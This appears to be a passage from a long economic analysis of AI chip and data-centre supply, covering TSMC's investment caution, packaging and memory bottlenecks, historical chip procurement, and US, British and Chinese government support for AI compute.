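TSMC is still spending cautiously for its size. Its capital expenditure was about 33 per cent of revenue in 2024, 34 per cent in 2025 and, on its own forecasts, about 35 per cent in 2026. Its investment has grown roughly as fast as its sales, whereas the hyperscalers have used up most of their free cash flow. At the end of September TSMC held $126 billion in cash and securities, enough for two years of investment at the 2026 rate, so it has the money to expand faster.

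Only part of the extra spending adds capacity. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, named rising equipment prices as the second reason for the larger budget, after demand. Each new generation of chips also needs a factory that costs more for the same number of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Capacity for the newest chips grows much faster, and TSMC expects its capacity for the latest generation, N2, to more than double in 2027.

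Some of the largest plans have no timetable. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing it to $265 billion. Analysts asked when it would spend the money, and Wei replied that the schedule would depend on the market and customers' needs. TSMC can therefore slow the project if AI demand weakens, which makes the total a poor guide to future capacity.

### How TSMC checks its customers' forecasts

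When an analyst asked Wei in January whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" about it and that investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning the chip designers and their customers, the cloud providers. The cloud providers showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford their plans. When he asked about electricity, the providers said they had arranged their power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

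By July TSMC was tracking the progress of buildings and racks at individual data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supplies, and they reported that the cloud providers were well prepared. The company also compares its customers' combined forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market. As Wei said in July, "all the truth together is not a truth". Two chip designers may each honestly expect to win the same order, which makes the combined forecast too high.

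These checks are far more careful than the telecoms industry's reliance on WorldCom's growth figures. The inspections can show whether a data centre will be ready for next year's chips. They are much less useful for predicting demand in 2029, when a factory begun now will be in full production, because that demand depends on what AI users will pay by then. The cloud providers' finances have also weakened since Wei looked at them in January, though TSMC reviewed them again and still concluded in October that demand exceeded supply.

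Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but has said he does not know whether it will dip before then. He is building anyway, partly because he does not want to leave business to competitors such as Samsung and Intel. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction. It normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its original target, but it is now adding factories for the older N3 generation in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

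Chip makers expand without guaranteed demand, but slowly. Wei said in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so that year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. In June he said TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck, according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). Four months later the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

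### Packaging and memory

An AI chip needs more than a processor. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of very fast memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used in 2025:

- about 12 per cent of advanced processor chips
- over 90 per cent of advanced packaging
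- over 90 per cent of HBM

AI designers could therefore get many more processors if factories switched from phone chips to AI chips, much as car makers' machine tools were switched to war work in 1942. Prices and demand are now causing some of the switching that a government order caused then. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion, while its revenue from smartphone chips fell from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. Phone sales were weak anyway because memory had become expensive, partly as a result of the AI boom.

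Packaging and HBM offered no such reserve, so suppliers had to build. The packaging figures below are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

| End of year | Packaging capacity (wafers a month) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 14,500 | – |
| 2024 | about 37,500 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | about 70,000 | 1.9x |

These rates are close to those of American aircraft production in 1942 and 1943, and TSMC achieved them without a state guarantee. A packaging line needs less capital than a chip factory, so TSMC would lose less money by building too many. In July Wei said that packaging was still so scarce that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he would welcome competitors' packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

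The American memory maker Micron estimated that the HBM market also grew, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Memory makers have sold their output further ahead than usual. In October 2025 the Korean company SK Hynix announced that it had customers for all the memory it would make in 2026. By December Micron was negotiating multiyear contracts with firmer commitments from customers than its usual agreements.

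A contract for next year's output fills an existing factory, but the contract's length matters more for a new one. If a customer signs a five-year contract on the day construction starts and the factory takes three years to open, the contract covers only the factory's first two years of production. A prepayment gives the manufacturer more protection because it gets the money before it builds. Micron received $600 million in prepayments in late 2023, but a large memory factory costs more than $10 billion.

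The shortage continued into late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory*, quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that TSMC was drawing up plans to make a type of advanced memory at Nvidia's request. Since Nvidia had to ask a company outside the memory business, it was evidently not getting enough from the existing memory makers, despite their contracts.

### Could chip buyers pay for the factories?

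Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean argue in Dwarkesh Podcast's article that chip buyers earn so much, compared with what the factories cost, that they could pay suppliers to expand. They call this a "fab capex overhang", a fab being a chip factory. Their calculation for 2025 goes as follows:

1. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years.
2. Nvidia used about 20 per cent of TSMC's capacity, so its share of that investment was $30 billion.
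3. If the factories last only five years, Nvidia used up $6 billion of factory in a year.
4. Nvidia turned this into about $200 billion of revenue and $100 billion of earnings.

On these figures, the factories cost only 3 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could have paid for a second, idle set and still kept most of its profit. Patel and Dean found the same imbalance further up the supply chain. One year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched what the five largest makers of chip-making equipment had spent on research and factories in 25 years.

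The comparison with revenue makes the argument look stronger than it is, since Nvidia's revenue also has to pay for memory, wages and the running costs of TSMC's factories. Past investment also understates the price of new capacity, because each generation of factory costs more. TSMC's own total for the five years to 2025 is $167 billion, slightly higher than theirs. But these corrections are too small to matter. In the quarter to October 2026 alone, Nvidia's gross profit was about $87 billion, more than TSMC will invest in all of 2026.

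Suppose a new factory costs $25 billion and Nvidia promises to cover the full cost if nobody needs it. Nvidia could lose at most $25 billion, which is less than a third of its gross profit in that quarter. If the factory lets Nvidia sell even a few more months' worth of chips, the promise is worth making. Patel and Dean did not expect Nvidia to pay for factories directly, but they are right that buyers could afford this kind of guarantee.

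### Why suppliers may still refuse

TSMC already has the cash to build, so a buyer who wanted it to expand would have to offer it protection against loss. TSMC could lose more than the cost of an empty factory. Its revenue should be about $176 billion in 2026, so if spare capacity forced it to cut prices by 10 per cent, it would lose almost $18 billion a year across all its factories. A guarantee on one new factory would not cover that. Solar manufacturers have had the same problem since 2023, when new factories also pushed down the prices that older factories could charge.

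A guarantee from Nvidia would also be as weak in an industry-wide slump as the guarantee in Ohio. TSMC makes chips for nearly all of Nvidia's rivals, and they might object if Nvidia gained first claim on a factory by paying for it. Wei regards customers' trust as one of the three foundations of TSMC's business.

Buyers could instead fund expansion by paying higher prices. Patel and Dean imagine hyperscalers telling suppliers that a couple of years of "outrageous margins" will repay the investment. TSMC's Wei said in July that he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because customers could not survive it, though he joked about envying a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent. TSMC's was about 68 per cent. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company was becoming more explicit about its bargaining power,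 so its restraint may not last.

High prices work less well for companies that make transformers, cooling equipment and turbines, whose factories take decades to pay off. If the buyer pays only on delivery, the supplier carries the risk while it builds, as the turbine makers do. Once the factory exists, the buyer can also press for a lower price, because the supplier has no other use for it. A nonrefundable advance payment would solve both problems, but the buyer would have to be equally sure of its own demand several years ahead.

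One project could come closer to the wartime leases. Elon Musk plans to build chip factories called Terafab, and TSMC said in October that it was discussing whether it could use their capacity. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such factory but left open who would own it. If Musk's companies owned the factory and TSMC ran it, Musk's companies would bear the loss from failed orders, as the American government did with the aircraft plants it leased out.

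### Skilled labour

Even guaranteed demand would not quickly produce more engineers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that the world's chips will provide more than 10³⁶ calculations in total by 2034. They still consider a significant expansion plausible.

That limit is well above the present trend. If the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, each able to do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, together they could do about 5 × 10²⁹ in a year. If that capacity kept growing 3.3x a year, the cumulative total by the end of 2034 would be about 2 × 10³⁴, roughly a fiftieth of the 10³⁶ limit. Reaching the limit by then would take growth of more than 5x a year for nine years. The finding therefore counts against an explosive expansion, such as a government might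 attempt in an emergency, but has little bearing on whether the recent growth rate can continue.

Labour may still slow individual factories. In January an analyst told TSMC's executives he had heard that the company was struggling to train engineers fast enough in Taiwan and the United States, and asked how large the shortage was. Wei talked about construction times and productivity but did not address the shortage. Developing a new generation of chips and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years, and he says there are no shortcuts, even for rivals with government money. Engineers have to run real wafers through the factory, find out why some chips fail and adjust the process, and a single batch takes about four months.

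Higher pay should increase the supply of construction workers more quickly. More than 5,000 people work at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of data centres would need about 417,000 workers. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and Patel and Dean expect high pay to draw enough of them from other projects for at least a few years. Chip makers can hire experienced process engineers only from one another. A long guarantee would help mainly by giving companies a reason to start training people before they need them.

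### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

The American government has created a market for chips before. In 1958 and 1959, Texas Instruments and Fairchild used their own money to invent the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. The first versions cost far more than separate components, so few businesses wanted them. But the builders of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft wanted them because they needed small, light, reliable guidance computers.

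The economist John Tilton published the sales, prices and government shares in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The number of circuits is calculated from his figures.

| Year | Sales ($ million) | Government share | Average price | Circuits sold (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 | 0.5 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 |
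| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 | 29 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 | 69 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 | 134 |

The number of circuits sold grew about 3.4x a year on average, while the price fell 40 per cent a year. Government purchases paid for the expensive early production, and manufacturers became more efficient as they made more. Lower prices then attracted computer makers and other private buyers. Their purchases rose from nothing in 1962 to about $70 million in 1966, nearly as much as the government's, and to almost $200 million in 1968.

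This happened while the government's purchases kept growing, from $4 million to about $115 million, so manufacturers never faced a sudden cut like the one in Spain's solar market. They also took risks of their own. In 1964 Fairchild began selling some circuits to businesses for less than they cost to make, expecting larger volumes to bring the cost down.

The government mainly helped by buying integrated circuits before private customers wanted them, whereas private buyers already want more AI chips than TSMC can supply. The whole industry sold $312 million of integrated circuits in 1968, or less than $3 billion in today's money. A single advanced factory now costs many times that and takes years to open. Buying the first chips at a high price was enough to start production in 1962, but a government that wanted more AI chips today would have to commit to the factories well before they produced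 any.

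## Government backing for AI compute in the United States and China

The builders of American missiles and spacecraft bought the first integrated circuits before anyone else would. The federal government instead supports today's AI industry by paying part of the cost of chip plants, lending to companies that private lenders consider risky, and offering land and electricity. It has not promised to buy computing power if other customers don't, so companies still bear the risk that their plants will sit idle. China's government has gone further by steering state-funded data centres towards Chinese chips.

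### Grants and tax credits for chip plants

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support semiconductor plants in the United States. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for Arizona plants that it then expected to cost more than $65 billion. The Commerce Department pays such grants as companies reach agreed milestones.

The act also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of the cost of building and equipping a chip plant. Congress raised it to 35 per cent in July 2025 for plants that enter service from 2026. The credit has no overall budget, so it could exceed the act's fund for grants and other incentives. Plants costing $100 billion would receive $35 billion in credits, almost as much as the whole fund.

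If a company builds a $25 billion plant and all of the cost qualifies, the credit returns $8.75 billion. If the plant then stands idle, the company still loses $16.25 billion, whereas a wartime aircraft maker in a government-owned plant would have lost almost nothing.

Much of this money pays companies to build plants in one country rather than another. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that building and running an advanced chip plant for ten years cost about 30 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. A subsidy that closes the gap can bring a plant to Arizona that TSMC would otherwise have built in Taiwan. That makes the American chip supply less vulnerable to a war or blockade, but it doesn't add to the world's compute unless TSMC builds more plants in total.

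### The stake in Intel and federal loans

In August 2025 the US government bought about 10 per cent of Intel, the largest American maker of processors, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government also received warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price, for another 5 per cent. It can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

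As a shareholder, the government gains or loses with Intel's other owners, but its stake brought no orders. A month before the deal, Intel had warned investors that it might stop developing 14A, its next generation of manufacturing technology, unless it found a significant outside customer.

Loans leave more of the risk with the company. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to industries it considers important to national security, and until recently concentrated on areas such as rare earths, critical minerals and drones. 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes talks in September on a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, the cloud company that leases data centres for Anthropic. The loan would have been the office's largest, and was meant for American production of data-centre components and the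 wider supply chain, not for another data centre.

A $5 billion Pentagon loan would be large for Fluidstack, which had raised about $2.3 billion in its two latest funding rounds. If the Pentagon charged 5 per cent interest and private lenders charged 10, Fluidstack would save $250 million a year. It would still owe the $5 billion even if its suppliers' factories had no orders. Taxpayers would lose money only if Fluidstack failed and its assets did not cover the debt.

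The office can provide more than $200 billion in financing over the next few years, sometimes in exchange for warrants or shares. That is a little over a quarter of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, and other industries will compete for the money. Most loans will probably be much smaller than Fluidstack's. In October the office offered a quantum-computing company a conditional loan of up to $150 million (Dina, 2026, *PsiQuantum loan*).

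The Energy Department also lends to power companies that serve data centres. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power producer, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The government loan lowered Constellation's borrowing costs, but Microsoft had already guaranteed demand by agreeing to buy the reactor's electricity for twenty years.

### Land, power and permits

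In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which dates from the Manhattan Project. An early permit helps a developer whose chips would otherwise sit in storage, but not one that lacks customers.

Electricity gives the government more influence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) reports that the US government controls the power for the Ohio campus that OpenAI has since agreed to lease. Japan is paying for the power separately under a trade deal that includes a $33 billion gas plant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also approached him.

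The US government did not need to guarantee demand because it had something several companies wanted. Nvidia took on part of the risk that OpenAI would stop paying. Federal control has not removed the long wait for new power plants and transmission lines.

| Federal support | What the company gets | What it can still lose if demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS grants | part of the construction cost | the rest of the cost |
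| Chip-plant tax credit | 35% of qualifying investment | the other 65% |
| Intel stake | capital from a new shareholder | about 90% of the loss falls on other shareholders |
| Pentagon and Energy Department loans | cheaper or larger loans | its own capital, and it still owes the debt |
| Land and permits | an earlier start | the whole investment |
| Power for the Ohio campus | electricity at a usable site | rent and the cost of chips |

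None of these measures is a promise to buy compute. Federal agencies buy AI services, but on a small scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million, if spent in one year, would equal about 0.1 per cent of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026.

The Pentagon has guaranteed demand in another industry. In the same month, it promised the mining company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for a rare-earth product used in magnets. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the other $50. It also guaranteed buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. Low Chinese prices had discouraged private investment in rare earths, whereas AI companies already want more chips than they can get. This may explain why the Pentagon has not offered chip makers similar terms.

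### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

Britain has made a small advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product not yet on the market if it meets specifications set in advance. In November 2025 the government offered to act as "first customer" for up to £100 million of new AI chips for public supercomputers (UK Government, 2025). The *UK AI Hardware Plan* raised the sum to £150 million in June 2026.

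The money is for inference chips, which run AI models after training, that outperform the best existing hardware. A company whose chip misses the specification gets nothing, so it bears the technical risk. The government takes on the risk that a working chip finds no buyer. According to the plan, many British companies would otherwise struggle to get past the prototype stage, because the large suppliers dominate the market and few customers will try an unproven design.

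The UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* includes the commitment in a £750 million budget for a national AI supercomputer. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had not yet awarded the commitment at the end of July. Its *Expression of Interest* (2026) gives that summer as the planned time for the award and early 2028 as the expected date for the chips to go live. A further £250 million will pay for other specialized chips, and £350 million for established hardware, the building and related infrastructure.

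The £150 million is about $205 million, which the four hyperscalers spend in roughly two and a half hours. It is also small for the start-ups that might compete for it. The British chip designer Fractile raised more than £500 million in a single round in November 2026, some of it from two public investors (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). No start-up could pay for a chip factory with an order of this size, and according to the plan, small companies struggle to get access to the world's few leading-edge factories.

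The commitment could still help a new design win private customers, as military orders did for integrated circuits. The plan does not require the chips to come from UK-based companies, according to Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*. The commitment will have worked if a large cloud company orders the same chip after 2028 without a subsidy.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the US government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", The Edge Singapore reported. With such a backstop, the government would have played the role for OpenAI that Broadcom plays for Anthropic.

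Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) also quotes unnamed officials who ruled out a backstop.

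Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, OpenAI had already proposed in a policy document that AI data centres should qualify for American manufacturing incentives. Applying the 35 per cent chip-plant credit to everything the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026 would cost about $255 billion. The actual cost would be lower because they build partly abroad and some of the spending would not qualify.

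Altman's post was also more open to public money than its opening suggested. He said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip plants, and that governments might reasonably build their own AI infrastructure or buy large amounts of computing power. Large public purchases would be much closer to guaranteed demand than a backstop is. He justified such purchases by saying that the public would own the capacity or decide how to use it, rather than only cover a company's losses.

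Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. In a letter to the White House published by the committee, she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* that technology companies differ from banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and no company there is too big to fail.

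Albergotti and Sacks's argument works well for the failure of one developer, but it is weaker for a slump across the industry. In a slump, a government might want to protect the banks and insurers that had lent for data centres, even if it didn't care which AI company survived.

Nvidia later gave OpenAI a private guarantee in Ohio. The talks with Fluidstack, ten months after the dispute, brought federal credit closer to AI data centres. They did not contradict what Sacks had said, because the loan would go to the supply chain and would not cover a developer's rent.

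### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

A government could also pay for the compute directly. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates what such a project could achieve if the government pooled private computing power and spent on the scale of its largest past projects.

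The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, equal to $122 billion in 2025. NASA's spending peaked at 0.8 per cent during the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure to calculate the largest possible training run, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware.
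2. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at first, and 1.3 times as many each following year.
3. The project uses all the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Lower-precision arithmetic doubles that maximum.
4. The chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

At the Manhattan Project's level of spending, the same calculation gives half as much compute. Berg and Ho check their result by projecting Nvidia's American sales, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate lies between the two results, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI had earlier expected runs of about that size at the end of the decade if training compute kept growing 4x a year.

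Private spending has since overtaken the project. The four hyperscalers expect to spend $732 billion in 2026 alone, equal to three years of the project at $244 billion a year. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3x a year, it passed the equivalent of 27 million H100s around the middle of 2026.

But no single organization controls all those chips, and their owners use many of them to serve customers. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would make the largest project four to five times bigger without any extra money and bring progress forward by about a year. They also warn that a thousandfold jump in scale needs a series of smaller test runs, which take time however much the government spends. A war over Taiwan might both prompt Washington to start the project and cut off the project's supply of chips.

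### What a state could add to private money

A government could guarantee demand on better terms than Nvidia can, because its income does not come from selling chips. Suppose it guaranteed $100 billion of computing rentals a year for five years by promising to rent whatever private customers did not. The promise would cost nothing while data centres were full. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a slump that left half the capacity idle for all five years, the expected cost would be $50 billion. In a slump, the government could use the idle computers. The most it could pay is $500 billion, or more than 1.5 per cent of one year's American GDP.

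A five-year government purchase commitment would be long enough for the owners of AI chips but too short for turbine makers and chip makers, whose factories take longer to build and pay off. To change these manufacturers' plans, the government would have to promise purchases for longer or guarantee the factories directly.

Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act of 1950 would speed up a single project more than the whole industry. Berg and Ho expect the US government to use the law. Their project needs 7.4 gigawatts of power, about a third of the turbine capacity GE Vernova plans to make per year by 2028. A priority rating could move those turbines to the front of the queue, but other data centres and towns would then wait longer. The law does not cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

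Pooling compute would take chips away from paying customers. If the government took over just the data centres that the hyperscalers are paying for in 2026, it would have to pay roughly $185 billion a year at first or leave the owners with the loss. A pooled project would therefore make the state the main buyer of AI compute, even if the government had planned only to organize the industry.

Berg and Ho expect the government to help most with power supply. A plant of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build. They propose either concentrating some of the 8.8 gigawatts of gas capacity already planned for 2027 at one site, which would cost about $8 billion, or requisitioning electricity from existing plants nearby. The slow schedule in Ohio suggests that controlling a site is not enough without such emergency measures. Requisitioning would be quicker, but it would take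 power from other users, which a government may find hard to justify outside a war.

### China's support for domestic chips

China's government supports both the supply of AI chips and the demand for them. Its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. It buys shares in chip makers and their suppliers, and local governments invest alongside it. Some of these investments failed completely. One company in Wuhan planned to spend 128 billion yuan on chip plants but closed in 2021 without producing a chip.

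On the demand side, regulators in China ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Most Chinese data centres have received some public money, so the rule covers much of the market.

The rule requires state-funded projects to buy only Chinese chips, but it does not guarantee how many they will buy. If the projects stop, Chinese chip makers lose those sales. German solar tariffs also failed to protect panel makers when installations fell. Chinese chip makers do have less reason to fear losing customers to Nvidia, as long as the government keeps the rule.

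Local governments also subsidize power. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Those chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. A data centre that uses 40 per cent more power at half the price pays 30 per cent less for electricity, so the largest discounts more than offset the chips' extra power use.

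Output was still low when these measures began. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its top chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is above Kessler's maximum, but Kessler had a reason to present the American controls as effective.

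Huawei's planned output of 600,000 910C chips would equal about 480,000 H100s, since a 910C is about 80 per cent as fast as an H100. That is little more than 1 per cent of the roughly 35 million H100 equivalents the world would add in 2026 if its stock of compute kept growing 3.3x a year. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Still, doubling in a year from such a small base is not exceptional, and the number of American fighter planes grew faster once the United States entered the war.

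Much of the gap is due to equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, uses older machines that need more steps to print the same pattern, which raises costs and spoils more chips. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use memory of its own design, but that depends on Chinese factories learning to make enough of it.

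In December 2025 Reuters reported that China's government was requiring chip makers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule could slow the next few plants if the domestic machines are worse, but it would also give Chinese toolmakers the orders they need to improve them, so it may do more for output later than now. China is a hard test of whether guaranteed demand can raise output, because foreign governments are withholding chipmaking equipment. American buyers face long waits for TSMC's chips but can still buy them.

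China has also built data centres that few people wanted. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing resources were idle. Local governments and inexperienced investors had put many centres in remote areas with cheap power, too far from users for fast responses. Other centres were designed for training models, when customers mainly wanted to run them. Data centres sat empty while good chips were scarce, because officials had rewarded construction without checking who would use it.

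### Speed, security and public losses

Supporters of state backing can argue that factories take a long time to build, so a government that waits for a crisis will act too late, as the US government did with synthetic rubber. Companies also have little reason to pay for protection against a war over Taiwan, because a spare plant in Arizona would benefit the whole country, not just its owner. The security argument supports paying for American chip plants even if they cost more. It is a much weaker argument for a guarantee for data centres, which companies are already building in the United States with their own money.

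The argument that government backing would speed up chip production depends on what is limiting supply. If chip makers are holding back because they fear new factories would sit idle, a promise to buy should lead them to build more. If they lack engineers or suitable machines, public money will mainly raise prices, at least for a few years. TSMC's caution suggests that fear of overbuilding plays some part, while China's experience shows that a protected market can do little without chipmaking equipment. People who think AI is already advancing too fast to be safe would see any acceleration as a drawback.

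Warren objected that companies would make risky bets and leave the public with the losses. A government can reduce this unfairness by charging for its guarantee or taking shares. The US government paid $20.47 for each Intel share, and the price was well above that by the end of 2025. But one profitable investment does not show that officials choose well, and a share of the gains does not make a large loss easier to bear. A government is most likely to have to pay out on a guarantee in a slump, when its tax revenue is also falling.

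Public backing can also keep too many plants open, as it did with solar factories in Chinese cities. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a surplus of them should shrink faster than a surplus of solar factories, but power stations and chip factories last much longer. A state could limit the risk of a surplus by capping the capacity it supports and lowering the cap as private demand grows. It would then have to turn away companies that wanted to build, which local officials in China have often been unwilling to do.

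Companies may not trust the promise. President Trump called on Congress in March 2025 to abolish the CHIPS Act, and five months later his administration turned Intel's remaining grants into a purchase of shares. Meanwhile, Congress made the chip-plant tax credit more generous. Any plant that meets the conditions qualifies for the credit, so officials cannot renegotiate it with one company, which may make it more dependable than a grant. But Congress can still change it for future plants, much as Spain cut its solar tariff.

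Individual deals also invite favouritism. *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may lend $15 billion to Hadrian, a start-up that would use the money to build defence factories. The venture-capital firm of the president's son had recently made a major investment in Hadrian. Because the proposed loan is three times the size of Fluidstack's, the public has good reason to ask whether politics influenced it, though the investment does not prove that it did. The same concern applies when a cabinet member helps choose who gets the electricity in Ohio.

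Open competition would reduce that risk. Britain is asking chip designers to meet a published standard, and many governments award solar contracts to the lowest bidder. A government that wanted to guarantee demand for compute could ask data-centre owners to bid the lowest guaranteed rent they would accept. The method works best when bidders offer nearly the same product, but an hour on one AI chip can be worth several times an hour on another. The government would also have to set the specification years before it knew which chips customers would want.
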